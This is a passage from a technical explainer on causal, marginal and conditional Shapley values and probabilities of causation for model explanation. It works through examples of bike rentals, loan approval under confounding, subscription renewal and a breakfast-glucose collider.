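Heskes and colleagues also split each feature's credit into two parts. When feature i is set after the features in S, its direct effect is the change in the expected output when the model receives the value x_i while the remaining features keep the distribution they had under do(S). Its indirect effect is the further change when do(X_i = x_i) also changes the distribution of the remaining features. Averaging each effect over the orders in which the features can be set gives the direct and indirect parts of the Shapley value.

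With f = βx2, everything that X1 gets is indirect, because the model doesn't use it, and everything that X2 gets is direct. A model that uses both features shows more. Let f = x1 + 3x2, keep α = 0.5, x1 = 2 and x2 = 1, and suppose that the average of X1 among cases with X2 = x2 is likewise 0.5x2. The prediction is 5, and the formulas in the supplement to *Causal Shapley Values* give these parts for the chain:

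| Method | X1 direct | X1 indirect | X2 direct | X2 indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Conditional | 1.75 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Causal | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Asymmetric causal | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

In the previous table, the conditional and causal values agreed for the chain only because the model ignored X1. Here the conditional method assigns temperature an effect of +0.25 on the prediction through the season, which is impossible if the season affects the temperature and not the reverse.

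All these effects are on the model's prediction. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* includes an example in which a model predicts the middle variable of a chain from both its cause and its effect. The prediction is 0.5 above average, and the causal Shapley values are 0.375 for the cause and 0.125 for the effect. The effect comes after the target in the chain and cannot influence it, but its credit is correct because the model uses it as an input.

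### Bike rentals in Washington

Heskes and colleagues tested the method on records of bike rentals in Washington, D.C., from 2011 and 2012. They trained XGBoost, a program that combines many decision trees, to predict the number of rentals each day. The model used seven features: the number of days since January 2011, two variables that encode the season as a position on a circle, temperature, "feeling" temperature, wind speed and humidity.

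The method used by Heskes and colleagues doesn't require a full causal graph of the weather, which would be hard to draw. The user sorts the features into groups and puts the groups in causal order, which here was the long-term trend, then the season, then the weather. For each group, the user also chooses an explanation for any remaining association between its features. If the explanation is a hidden common cause, setting one feature doesn't change the others in the group, but if the features affect one another, it does. Heskes and colleagues chose a common cause for the two season variables and mutual influence for the weather.

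They also prove that the older methods are special cases of this scheme. Putting all features in one group and attributing every association to hidden common causes produces marginal values, while assuming that the features influence each other produces conditional values. An analyst who uses either method without drawing a graph therefore makes the same calculation as someone who drew the corresponding graph.

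October 10 and December 3, 2012 had nearly the same temperature, 13 and 13.27 degrees Celsius, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Marginal values explained both days in almost the same way, mainly by temperature. Asymmetric values put most of the weight on the season. Causal values put weight on both season and temperature, and explained the two days differently because 13 degrees is cool for October and warm for December.

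To see how this happens in the linear model, take an autumn day (x1 = 1) and a winter day (x1 = −1), both with average temperature (x2 = 0), and keep α = 0.5 and β = 3. The prediction is 0 on both days.

| Method | Autumn: season, temperature | Winter: season, temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Causal | 0.75, −0.75 | −0.75, 0.75 |
| Asymmetric causal | 1.5, −1.5 | −1.5, 1.5 |

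According to the causal values, the autumn day had a favourable season and disappointing weather, and the winter day had the opposite. This is more informative than two zeros, but it describes seasons and weather as well as the model. The model would give the same output for both days if it received only the temperature.

Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis with the same features and groups in *shapr*, a package for the statistical language R. The causal order reduces the number of feature sets to evaluate from 128 to 20 for asymmetric values. As in the original study, these values were often larger for the season than for temperature, while the ordinary marginal and conditional values tended to be larger for temperature. The two asymmetric versions barely differed. The comparison left out the ordinary causal values, the method that Heskes and colleagues recommend, so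 it confirms only the contrast between the asymmetric values and the ordinary marginal and conditional ones.

Giving the two season variables a common cause also creates a problem. They are the cosine and sine of the date, so each pair of values lies on a circle. Setting one and drawing the other independently of it produces points off the circle, which correspond to no day of the year. Computing causal values can therefore require running the model on impossible inputs, a criticism more often made of marginal values.

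### Does an ignored feature deserve credit?

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that explaining an algorithm does not require a causal graph of its features. They distinguish a feature of the world from the corresponding input to the algorithm. The two normally have the same value, but someone could enter a different one. An explanation of the algorithm concerns interventions on its inputs, and changing one input does not change the others. The other inputs therefore keep their usual joint distribution, which leads to marginal values. This requires knowing only that inputs cause outputs, not how season affects temperature.

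Janzing and colleagues give the example of a model f = x1 with a second feature that always equals the first. Both features are 0 or 1 with equal probability. When both are 1, conditional values give each feature 0.25, although the model never uses the second. Marginal values give the first feature 0.5 and the second 0. They regard the second feature's 0.25 as a plain error, because a method that gives an unused input a nonzero score fails to describe the function it was meant to explain. They add that SHAP often computed marginal values as an approximation to the conditional ones its theory called for. They argue that the theory was wrong to call for conditional values, so attempts to "improve" the approximation made matters worse.

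Heskes and colleagues accept that explanations should use interventions, but they intervene on the features in the world. They object that marginal values can represent only direct effects, so a root cause that works entirely through other features, such as a genetic marker, gets no credit. They support this with norm theory from psychology, according to which people explain an event by comparing it with what would have been normal. Whether a temperature of 13 degrees is normal depends on the season, so a good explanation should take the season into account.

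This argument is about what people find natural, and Heskes and colleagues acknowledge that user studies have yet to confirm it for their method. They also cite two psychological theories that support different ways of dividing the credit. According to one, people average over possible scenarios, which favours the even split. According to the other, people blame the first event in a sequence, which favours the root-cause pattern. Heskes and colleagues recommend asymmetric causal values when there is a clear order in time, and otherwise prefer the ordinary version because it is less sensitive to mistakes in the graph. Adding an arrow of zero strength can change asymmetric values abruptly, as happens with an exclusive-or model.

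Frye and colleagues also want credit to reflect causes in the world, but they see the symmetry axiom as the problem, because it requires equal credit for features that carry the same information about the prediction. They argue that if one feature completely determines another, an analyst might reasonably give all the credit to the cause. Revealing causes first gives more credit to root causes, while revealing effects first gives more to immediate causes.

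Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on US census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, and required age, sex, native country and race to come before the other eight features. Sex had a relatively small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, worth about 3 percentage points of the model's 85% accuracy. Sex helps to predict marital status, occupation and working hours, which the model uses. Someone checking the model for discrimination would miss this if they used marginal values. However, the figure is not purely causal. It is based on conditional values, so features at the same stage, such as race and native country, can get credit for each other's effects just because they are correlated.

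They also object that marginal values rely on impossible combinations of features. In the census data, drawing features independently can produce someone who is both "never married" and a "husband", and the model's output for such a person may mean little. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, see problems with both marginal and conditional values. Marginal values take the model outside the data it learned from, while conditional values require another model of how the features are related. They call the disagreement about unused features the "indirect influence" debate, and they note that crediting an unused feature can be desirable when it reveals that another feature is a proxy for it, as in redlining, where a lender's use of neighbourhoods stands in for race.

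In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that marginal values (which they call "interventional") suit questions about a particular model, and conditional values suit questions about the world that produced the data. In one test, they trained a linear model without body mass index as an input to predict deaths in a health survey of 25,535 people. Marginal values gave body mass index no credit, but conditional values gave it some because it correlates with features such as waist size.

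Two further experiments support the division. In the first, Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Ranking the genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking by marginal values, since a sparse model tends to use only one gene from a correlated group. The second used loans from LendingClub, a lending site. For each applicant, the researchers set features to their average one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, and measured how far the predicted risk of default fell. The predicted risk fell much faster when they ranked the features by marginal rather than conditional values.

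The loan experiment doesn't show that marginal values give applicants better advice, because its test sets one feature to its average and leaves the others alone, which is exactly the change a marginal value measures in a linear model. Chen and colleagues explain the result in much the same way. A real applicant who found steady work might also build up savings, but the test holds savings fixed. If she wants to know what to change in her life, she is asking about interventions on features in the world, and causal values fit that question better than either method in the experiment.

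Much of the dispute disappears once the intervention is explicit. Entering "January" instead of "July" in the season field never changes the bike firm's forecast, so a value of zero is right for finding out which fields the model uses. Moving the day from July to January does change the forecast, through the temperature, so a value above zero is right for finding out what depends on the season. NEC, SUF and NESUF suit the second purpose, because they use the inputs a case would have if the feature were different. A NESUF of 0.6 and a marginal Shapley value of zero can therefore both be correct for the same feature and model. In the fork, both interventions give X a score of zero, and conditional Shapley values are wrong for either purpose.

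### Replies and applications since 2025

The disagreement continues. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of methods, calls marginal values the natural choice for finding faults in a model and conditional values the natural choice for measuring predictive importance. It adds that a causal reading of marginal values assumes that one can change each feature independently. In the bike example, this is true of the database fields but not of the actual season and temperature.

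*Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) criticises both versions of causal values. Ordinary causal values include orders in which temperature comes before season, so temperature gets credit for warmth caused by the season. Asymmetric values avoid this, but they never give a cause credit for how it combines with its effects. The paper's alternative, DAG-SHAP, gives credit to arrows instead of features. The arrow from season to temperature must come before the arrow from temperature to the prediction, but an arrow directly from season to the prediction can come at any point. A feature's credit is the sum of the credit given to its outgoing arrows. When the model does not use the season, this produces the root-cause pattern, so the example with a prediction of 3 gives (3, 0).

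Sun and colleagues illustrate the difference with a feature X1 between 0 and 1, a feature X2 that equals X1 plus an independent amount between 0 and 1, and a model that outputs the larger of the two. For the input (1, 2), they report credits of 0.75 and 1.25 with ordinary causal values and 1.5 and 0.5 with DAG-SHAP, and they conclude that X1 rightly gets more than X2. These figures mix two baselines, because they count the output as 0 when nothing is known but otherwise average over the independent part of X2. The average output is actually 1, since X2 is never smaller than X1 and has an average of 1. With a baseline of 1, ordinary causal values give 0.25 and 0.75, and DAG-SHAP gives 0.5 to each. An equal division makes sense, because X2 = 2 consists of 1 from X1 and 1 of its own. DAG-SHAP still moves credit towards the root cause, but the claim that X1 deserves the larger share depends on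 the baseline of 0.

Sun and colleagues point out that do-Shapley values use the expected target after an intervention, whereas causal Shapley values use the expected prediction. If long summer evenings encouraged cycling whatever the temperature, do-Shapley values would credit the season for that effect, but causal Shapley values for a model that uses only temperature would not. Computing do-Shapley values used to require a separate formula for each set of features. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) proposes training a single causal model of all the variables and estimating every term from it, provided that the graph allows each term to be calculated from the data. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, also explain the target, but they intervene on the other features and only observe the one they are scoring, which matters when a feature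 is a collider.

*Causal SHAP* (Ng and colleagues, 2025) learns a graph from the data with the PC algorithm, which looks for patterns of independence. It then adjusts each feature's credit by the estimated strength of its causal links to the target. The algorithm can't distinguish a chain from a fork using two correlated features alone, so the crucial arrow in the bike example would remain undecided. The weights also reflect effects on the target, but a model may rely on a feature that has no such effect.

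Most of the recent applications are in medicine. *A Causal Perspective on Shapley Values*, a set of slides by Heskes's co-author Bucur, lists a 2025 study by Su and colleagues that used causal Shapley values to handle confounding when predicting deaths among haemodialysis patients. Another 2025 paper, by Tyrovolas and colleagues, proposes causal explanations for cancer diagnosis. Banerjee and colleagues considered three plausible causal orders in an earlier study of social and economic conditions and the spread of COVID-19 in the United States.

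## Loans and subscription renewals: features that share a common cause

In the hotel example, the season explained the whole association between temperature and the forecast. Often a common cause explains only part of an association because the feature also has its own effect, and a correct score has to separate that effect from the part due to the common cause.

Take a lender whose model uses three inputs. C is 1 for the half of applicants who have a high income. X is 1 for applicants with a clean payment record. A high income makes it easier to pay bills on time, so X agrees with C in 80% of cases. The third input, W, ranks the requested loan from 0 (the smallest) to 1 (the largest) and is unrelated to the other two. The model approves an application when W is below 0.1 + 0.2X + 0.6C, so this sum is also the probability of approval. For 1,000 applicants:

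| Income | Payment record | Applicants | Approved | Approved if the record were clean | Approved if it were not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Clean | 400 | 360 | 360 | 280 |
| High | Not clean | 100 | 70 | 90 | 70 |
| Low | Clean | 100 | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| Low | Not clean | 400 | 40 | 120 | 40 |
| All | | 1,000 | 500 | 600 | 400 |

The lender approves 78% of applicants with a clean record (390 of 500) and 22% of the others, so the no-graph estimate of NESUF is 0.56. Adjusting for income gives the true figure:

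P(o|do(X=1)) = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.6

P(o|do(X=0)) = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.4

NESUF = 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2

Monotonicity holds for every applicant, because a clean record raises the threshold by 0.2 and changes neither income nor the requested amount.

NEC covers the 390 approved applicants with a clean record. The model would have refused 100 of them without that record (80 with a high income and 20 with a low income), so NEC is 100/390 = 0.26. The no-graph estimate is 0.56/0.78 = 0.72, which wrongly implies that nearly three quarters of these applicants, rather than about a quarter, needed a clean record to be approved. SUF has the same two values because the example is symmetrical.

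### The error in the shortened formulas

The shortened formulas of Takahashi and colleagues, which overstated Maeve's SUF, overstate NEC here too:

[P(o'|do(x')) − P(o'|x)] / P(o|x) = (0.6 − 0.22) / 0.78 = 0.49

The two refusal rates in the numerator describe different groups. The first, 0.6, is the rate if none of the 1,000 applicants had a clean record. The second, 0.22, is the actual rate among the 500 who have one. Of those 500, 80% have a high income, compared with 50% of all applicants, so they would be refused less often than average even without a clean record. The formula that Galhotra and colleagues prove for LEWIS uses the incomes of the 500. Their refusal rate without a clean record is then 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.42, which gives a score of (0.42 − 0.22) / 0.78 = 0.26.

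The shortened formula therefore corrects for only part of the confounding. Its numerator, 0.38, is halfway between the 0.56 obtained without a graph and the correct 0.2, because half of the applicants have a clean record. For any feature with two values, the shortened NEC removes a share P(x) of the bias, and the shortened SUF removes a share P(x'). If only one applicant in ten had a clean record, nine tenths of the bias would remain in the shortened NEC.

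The formula can also give a positive score to a feature that has no effect. For the hotel, it gives the temperature an NEC of (0.5 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.375, although changing the temperature would not affect any forecast.

The identity that links NEC and SUF to NESUF quickly reveals the error. The correct scores give 0.2, which matches NESUF, but the shortened scores give 0.39 × 0.49 + 0.39 × 0.49 = 0.38.

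The lower bound for NEC from Tian and Pearl, which is exact under monotonicity, does use the population-wide effect of an intervention, but compares it with the population-wide approval rate:

NEC = [P(o) − P(o|do(x'))] / P(x, o) = (0.5 − 0.4) / 0.39 = 0.26

They also split this result into the no-graph estimate, 0.72, and a correction for confounding, −0.46. Their formula applies only to features with two values. With more values, P(o) includes people who have neither x nor x', so an analyst needs the LEWIS version.

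The error doesn't affect Takahashi and colleagues' simulations, which report only NESUF.

### Which common causes matter

Income matters in this example because it affects the payment record and is also an input to the model. Galhotra and colleagues state the backdoor criterion for their scores in terms of the feature and the model's inputs, not the target. A hidden cause of both the feature and the target can influence which model the lender gets from training, but the trained model is a fixed function of its inputs, and the scores describe that function.

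Suppose a second lender's model uses only the payment record. Half of all applicants are conscientious, and 80% of them have a clean record, compared with 20% of other applicants. Conscientious people repay 90% of the time and others 50%, whatever their record. Among people with a clean record, 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82% repay, compared with 58% of the rest. If the lender requires a predicted repayment rate above 70%, it will approve everyone with a clean record and nobody else.

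All three scores for the payment record are 1, and they are correct even though nobody measured conscientiousness. They measure the record's effect on the model's decision, so a reader would be misled only by taking them to be about repayment. The record has no effect on repayment. If a firm could delete late payments from its clients' files, every client would get a loan, but none would become more likely to repay it.

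A hidden cause shared by the feature and another input is often harmless too, because the lender has every input on file. If the feature affects none of the other inputs, the analyst can adjust for them directly, as with savings when age was unrecorded. The same applies to the graph in which a genetic predisposition causes both obesity and sleep apnoea. The problem is harder when the feature affects another input and a hidden cause affects both. Adjusting for that input removes part of the feature's effect, but leaving it out keeps the association that the hidden cause creates.

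### Working without the common cause

An auditor who has the first lender's payment records and decisions but no income data can use Tian and Pearl's results to bound the scores, but NEC and SUF could still be anywhere between 0 and 1, and NESUF anywhere between 0 and 0.78. Assuming monotonicity doesn't narrow these ranges, but it does imply that the approval rate would be between 0.5 and 0.89 if everyone had a clean record, and between 0.11 and 0.5 if nobody did. If an experiment found a rate outside these limits, either monotonicity was false or the experiment had drawn on a different population.

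The auditor can learn more by asking how strong the hidden cause would have to be. *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies* (Zhang and Small, 2026) describes a method that requires only a published estimate and its confidence interval. The reader asks how much the two groups would have differed even without the treatment, which here is a clean payment record. This difference is the baseline gap. Assuming monotonicity, the auditor's NEC is (0.56 − baseline gap) / 0.78.

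| Baseline gap | NEC |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.72 |
| 0.1 | 0.59 |
| 0.2 | 0.46 |
| 0.36 (the true gap) | 0.26 |
| 0.56 | 0 |

The true gap is 0.36 because a high income raises the probability of approval by 0.6 and is 60 percentage points more common among people with a clean record (0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36). Since a difference in how common something is can't exceed 100 percentage points, a single yes-or-no factor with a constant effect can't create a gap larger than that effect. If the auditor had good reason to think that the only hidden factor changed the chance of approval by at most 0.3, NEC would be at least 0.33.

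Zhang and Small use similar reasoning to compare hidden factors with measured ones. In a study they re-examine, women who had lost a sibling in childhood or adolescence completed 0.52 fewer years of education than other women. The study didn't record whether the dead sibling had been disabled, and a disability could have affected both the death and the surviving sister's schooling. Having a mother who gave birth as a teenager was associated with 0.23 fewer years. If the sibling's disability had no larger an effect than that, it couldn't explain the whole difference. But the comparison is inconclusive once Zhang and Small allow for sampling error, because the effect of the death could be as small as 0.34 years and that of the mother's teenage birth as large as 0.38.

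Their other examples show that a hidden cause can sometimes explain even a large difference. In a study of 36,975 smokers and matched non-smokers, the smokers were about nine times as likely to die of lung cancer. To explain even the low end of the confidence interval, a hidden cause would have to make smokers five times as likely to die of it even if they had not smoked. Geneticists later found a variant that affects both smoking and lung cancer, but its odds ratio for cancer was only 1.7. In a 1976 study, cancer patients who took vitamin C lived about 160 days longer than similar patients who did not, and at least 100 days longer allowing for sampling error. Randomised trials later found no effect. The study hadn't adjusted for the stage of the disease, and doctors had apparently classed the vitamin C patients as terminally ill much earlier than the others, so a gap of 100 days was quite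 plausible even if the vitamin did nothing.

Partial knowledge of the graph can also narrow the bounds. Without monotonicity, the population-wide effects in the loan example put NESUF between 0.2 and 0.42. Calculating the bounds separately for high and low incomes and averaging them gives 0.2 to 0.3. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (Xie and Li, 2026) extends this approach to incomplete graphs and to variables with more than two values. The method writes each known fact as a constraint and finds the lowest and highest scores that satisfy all of them. It can combine facts about two variables even when no single data set records both. Narrowing the bounds in the loan example still requires the effects of interventions, which the auditor doesn't know.

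von Kügelgen, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Recourse in Partially and Fully Confounded Settings Through Bounding Counterfactual Effects*, address the difficult case, in which hidden causes connect features that also affect each other. They want to tell a refused applicant which action would change the decision. Their method lists every way in which a feature could respond to its causes. A yes-or-no feature with one yes-or-no cause can respond in four ways: always yes, always no, the same as the cause or the opposite. The method then considers every mix of these responses that fits the records, and finds the lowest and highest average prediction after the action. If the lowest is above 0.5, the action is enough on average, though not necessarily for each applicant.

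Whether this helps depends largely on the model. Suppose X affects Z, hidden causes affect both, and the model's output is 0.2 + 0.4X + 0.3Z. An applicant with X = 0 and Z = 0 scores 0.2 and is refused. Changing X to 1 would raise the score to 0.6 if Z stayed at 0 and to 0.9 if Z rose to 1, so the applicant would be approved whatever the hidden causes are. If the output were 0.2 + 0.2X + 0.4Z, the same change would give 0.4 or 0.8, and we couldn't tell which from the records. Knowing that some pairs of features have no hidden common cause can tighten the bounds, but it also makes the search harder because the problem is no longer linear.

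### The renewal simulation

Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, simulated 10,000 customers of a subscription company using equations they wrote. They trained XGBoost to predict renewal from eight features, and withheld two other variables from the model, how much each customer needed the product and how many bugs the customer encountered. For each feature, they compared the SHAP plot with the true effect on renewal, which they found by fixing the feature's value and rerunning the equations.

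| Feature | True effect on renewal | SHAP plot | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Positive | Matches | Not needed |
| Ad spend | None | Positive | Adjusting for the other features works |
| Sales calls | Positive | Too small | A model without the features that calls affect |
| Discount | Small and positive | Negative | Adjustment fails |
| Bugs reported | None | Positive | Needs the hidden variables or an experiment |

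The economy came out right because it is unrelated to every other cause of renewal, recorded or hidden.

Ad spend has no effect on renewal, but the company spends more on advertising to customers who use the product often or have recently upgraded, and both usage and upgrades make renewal more likely. For nine in ten customers, ad spend is set at 90% to 99% of the monthly usage figure. XGBoost favours simple models, so it may rely on ad spend, a single feature that summarises both real causes.

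Adjustment can fix the problem because both causes are recorded. Dillon and colleagues used double machine learning, which trains one model to predict ad spend from the other features and another to predict renewal from the same features. It then tests whether the unpredicted part of ad spend is related to the unpredicted part of renewal. They found no evidence that ad spend affects renewal (p = 0.85). In the loan example, the same procedure would remove the parts of the payment record and the decision that income predicts, leaving the correct effect of 0.2.

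Sales calls have the opposite problem. They lead to further interactions with the customer, and the model attributes much of the calls' effect to those interactions. The equations in Dillon and colleagues' simulation suggest that removing interactions from the model would not capture the full effect, although they write that it would. In the renewal equation, each call adds 0.005 directly, 0.015 through interactions and 0.018 by increasing the customer's need for the product. Need in turn affects the discount, monthly usage and bug reports, so the model could still attribute some of the calls' effect to these features. The model they actually trained for the repair avoids this problem by using sales calls alone, which works because nothing in the simulation affects both sales calls and renewal.

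A customer's need for the product is a hidden cause of both discounts and renewals. The sales team gives larger discounts to customers who seem to need the product less, and those customers are less likely to renew. In the equations, a one-unit increase in need (about one standard deviation) directly multiplies the odds of renewal by 3.5, whereas going from no discount to the maximum of 50% multiplies them by only 1.2. The model therefore learned to associate discounts with cancellations. Double machine learning also estimated that discounts have a large negative effect on renewal, because the other features only partly measure a customer's need.

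Bug reports are misleading for a similar reason. People who need the product use it more, find more bugs and report more of what they find. Reporting a bug has no effect on renewal, and encountering one makes renewal slightly less likely.

Dillon and colleagues don't discuss how well the plot for monthly usage matches the true effect of usage on renewal. Customers' need for the product raises both usage and renewal, so the plot probably exaggerates that effect.

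A plot that is wrong about a feature's effect on actual renewals can still describe the model correctly. If the company offered a customer a larger discount, the predicted chance of renewal would fall while the actual chance rose. Estimating effects on the prediction and on actual renewal also requires different corrections. A discount affects none of the model's other inputs, so an analyst can score its effect on the prediction by adjusting for them, even when the customer's need is hidden. Monthly usage is harder because it affects bug reports through the number of bugs encountered, and hidden need affects both usage and bug reports. Adjustment therefore can't isolate the effect of usage on the prediction.

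When the graph is uncertain, Dillon and colleagues consider it generally safer to control for a feature than to leave it out. Omitting a confounder tends to create a false influence, while controlling for an effect of the feature being scored tends to hide or divide a real one. The rule can fail for a collider, because controlling for it can also create a false association.

When causes are hidden, they recommend randomised experiments, or methods that exploit accidental or partial randomness. The company could email a random selection of customers to encourage them to try a new feature, and use the emails to estimate the feature's effect. It could compare groups that received a change at different times. If customers qualified for an offer at $5,000 of monthly revenue, it could compare those just above and just below that amount.

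### Can attributions reveal confounding?

Several recent studies examine whether feature scores can help find confounders or measure the bias they cause. *ConfoundingSHAP* (Brockschmidt, Thies and colleagues, 2026) uses Shapley values to divide the confounding bias among the recorded features. For each set of features, it calculates the bias that remains after adjusting for that set. This is the adjusted difference between treated and untreated cases minus the effect found after adjusting for every recorded feature. In the loan example, with a clean record as the treatment and approval as the outcome, the bias is 0.56 − 0.2 = 0.36 with no adjustment. It stays at 0.36 after adjusting for the requested amount and falls to 0 after adjusting for income, so income gets the full 0.36 and the requested amount gets 0.

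Ordinary SHAP values can fail to show which features are confounders. Suppose some applicants' banks paid their bills automatically. Automatic payment would then have large SHAP values in a model of who has a clean record, although it isn't a confounder unless it also affects approval other than through the record. Income, the only confounder, would have SHAP values of zero in a model of how much a clean record helps, because the record adds 0.2 at both income levels.

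*Confounding SHAP*, a worked example from shapiq, a Python package for Shapley values, applies the idea to 200 simulated cases. The raw difference between treated and untreated cases is 1.29 and the estimated effect is 0.49, so the bias is 0.80. The true confounder scores 1.11, and the other three features score between −0.21 and 0.11, although none of them is a confounder. With so few cases, chance probably explains much of their nonzero scores. The method assumes that the recorded features include every confounder, so it can't reveal a hidden one.

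*Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (Donnelly, Katta and colleagues, 2025) allows for hidden variables, but it measures how much a feature helps to predict the target, not the feature's effect on one model's output. Its method examines all models that predict nearly as well as the best one. A hidden variable divides the population into groups, each with its own best model. If these models also predict reasonably well for the whole population, they are among the models examined, so the range of importance across that set includes the feature's importance in each of them.

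Donnelly and colleagues applied this method to credit records from FICO, a company that produces credit scores. An external risk score was important in every nearly optimal model, the best of which was right 71% of the time. When they included models with an accuracy of 68%, some did not need the risk score. They conclude that other features could easily replace it. Their result shows only that the records can't rule this out, because nobody has yet found a hidden feature that would replace the score.

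Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether attributions can expose a confounded feature in images. They trained models to distinguish cats from dogs in three settings. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures in the first setting, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third. The watermark therefore helped distinguish the animals only in the first setting. The AUROC of the models trained in that setting, which is the probability of ranking a random dog picture above a random cat picture, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on both, which shows that they used it.

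Clark and colleagues then applied five popular methods that assign importance to each pixel. All five highlighted the watermark in models from every setting. Whether a test picture had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in that area's importance, while whether the watermark had been a clue in training explained at most 3%. In an influential 2019 study, Lapuschkin and colleagues used one of these methods to argue that a model relied on a photographer's watermark to recognise horses. Clark and colleagues' results suggest that the method might have highlighted the watermark even if the model had not relied on it.

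The highlights may accurately describe the model. The models trained without watermarks also did worse on watermarked pictures, with AUROC falling from 0.90 to 0.85 when most of the watermarks were on dogs, so the watermark did affect their output. But the highlights couldn't distinguish these models from the ones that had learned to use the watermark as a clue. Testing the models on pictures where the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs could tell them apart.

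## Breakfast, blood sugar and diabetes: a collider among the features

Controlling for the other features can remove the influence of common causes, but it does harm when one of those features is a collider. Martin and Haufe illustrate this with a blood test. A doctor measures a patient's glucose, G, to find out whether the patient has diabetes, but the patient has ignored the instruction to skip breakfast. The carbohydrate in the breakfast, C, raises glucose, and so does diabetes, Y:

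G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + U

In this simulated population, 15% of patients have diabetes. C has an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 25, and the random error U has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. Breakfast and diabetes are independent. The graph is C → G ← Y, so the collider is glucose, a feature. The target, diabetes, is a cause of one of the features, as is common in medical diagnosis, where doctors infer a disease from its effects.

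C alone carries no information about diabetes, but it helps a model interpret the glucose reading. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor because a model can use it to suppress noise in another feature.

### How the ideal model uses breakfast

Subtracting the part of glucose that comes from breakfast leaves R = G − 0.4C, which equals 85 + 40Y + U. R therefore averages 85 in patients without diabetes and 125 in patients with it. Comparing the two normal distributions gives the evidence that a reading provides, as a log likelihood ratio:

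[(R − 85)² − (R − 125)²] / (2 × 10²) = 0.4(R − 105)

Before the test, the log-odds of diabetes are ln(0.15/0.85) = −1.73. The ideal model adds the two:

log-odds of diabetes = 0.4(R − 105) − 1.73 = 0.4(G − 0.4C − 109.3)

For three patients who all have a glucose of 130, it gives very different answers:

| C | G − 0.4C | Probability of diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 114 | 87% |
| 60 | 106 | 21% |
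| 80 | 98 | 1% |

All three predictions are right. A large breakfast is enough to explain a reading of 130, but after a small one, diabetes is the more likely explanation. The table does not show that large breakfasts prevent diabetes.

### Eating more or changing the record

Suppose the model flags patients whose predicted probability of diabetes is above 50%, including the patient with C = 40. If this patient had eaten 40 more, glucose would have been 16 higher and the model would have subtracted 16 more, so the prediction would still be 87%. The same holds for every patient, because the model depends only on G − 0.4C, and changing C doesn't change that difference. NEC, SUF and NESUF are therefore exactly 0 for C, with or without monotonicity.

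Changing C from 40 to 80 in the patient's record, with glucose still at 130, would instead cut the predicted probability from 87% to 1%. This change would reverse the decision for 51% of the patients with C = 40 whom the model flags.

An analyst could confuse the two questions by including glucose in the context k, the same mistake as including Maeve's savings. At a glucose of 130, the SUF formula would then give a score of 1 for changing C from 80 to 40. The no-graph estimate is 0, which is correct, because breakfast and the prediction are independent in the data, so ignoring the graph causes less error here than controlling for glucose.

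Raising glucose from 110 to 150 by intervention leaves breakfast unchanged, so glucose has a high NESUF of 0.94. A drug that lowered a patient's glucose would make a positive decision less likely, but the patient would still have diabetes.

### What Shapley values make of the same patients

Martin and Haufe compare several kinds of Shapley value on this example. The table applies their definitions to the patients with C = 40 and C = 80, who both have a glucose of 130. The gap to divide between the two features is 0.87 − 0.15 = 0.72 for the first patient and 0.01 − 0.15 = −0.14 for the second.

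| Method | C = 40: breakfast | C = 40: glucose | C = 80: breakfast | C = 80: glucose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (conditional) | 0.34 | 0.37 | −0.08 | −0.06 |
| Causal | 0.24 | 0.47 | −0.18 | 0.05 |
| Asymmetric | 0 | 0.72 | 0 | −0.14 |
| do-Shapley | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Intrinsic causal contribution | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cc-Shapley | 0 | 0.37 | 0 | −0.06 |

Ordinary values give breakfast almost as much credit as glucose for the first patient. Across the whole population, large breakfasts get negative values, which a reader could easily mistake for a health benefit. All of this credit comes from the order in which glucose comes first. Learning C alone doesn't change the probability of diabetes, but learning it after glucose changes it a great deal, because conditioning on glucose, the collider, opens the path between breakfast and diabetes.

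Causal Shapley values have the same problem for a different reason. They use interventions, but they differ from the counterfactual scores because they average over the order in which the calculation sets the features. If it sets C first, glucose responds and the output doesn't change, so C correctly gets zero. If it sets glucose to 130 first, glucose can no longer respond to breakfast, so C gets the effect of editing the record. The causal value for C is the average of these two results.

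Using only orderings that put causes first removes that effect. Martin and Haufe show this for a version of asymmetric values that explains the target, and asymmetric causal values also give breakfast a value of zero. Heskes and colleagues would also choose asymmetric causal values here, since breakfast comes before the blood test.

Asymmetric values also have a drawback. X gets credit if it affects the target through M, but not if the target affects X through M. In the second case, the required order puts M before X, and X adds no information once M is known. For example, if diabetes raises glucose and high glucose makes people thirsty, thirst would get a value of zero, even though it is associated with diabetes and could help a doctor who has no glucose reading.

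Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*, introduced do-Shapley values for the effects of features on a real outcome. The formula is

φ(j) = Σ over sets S without j of weight(S) × { E[Y|do(S, X_j)] − E[Y|do(S)] }

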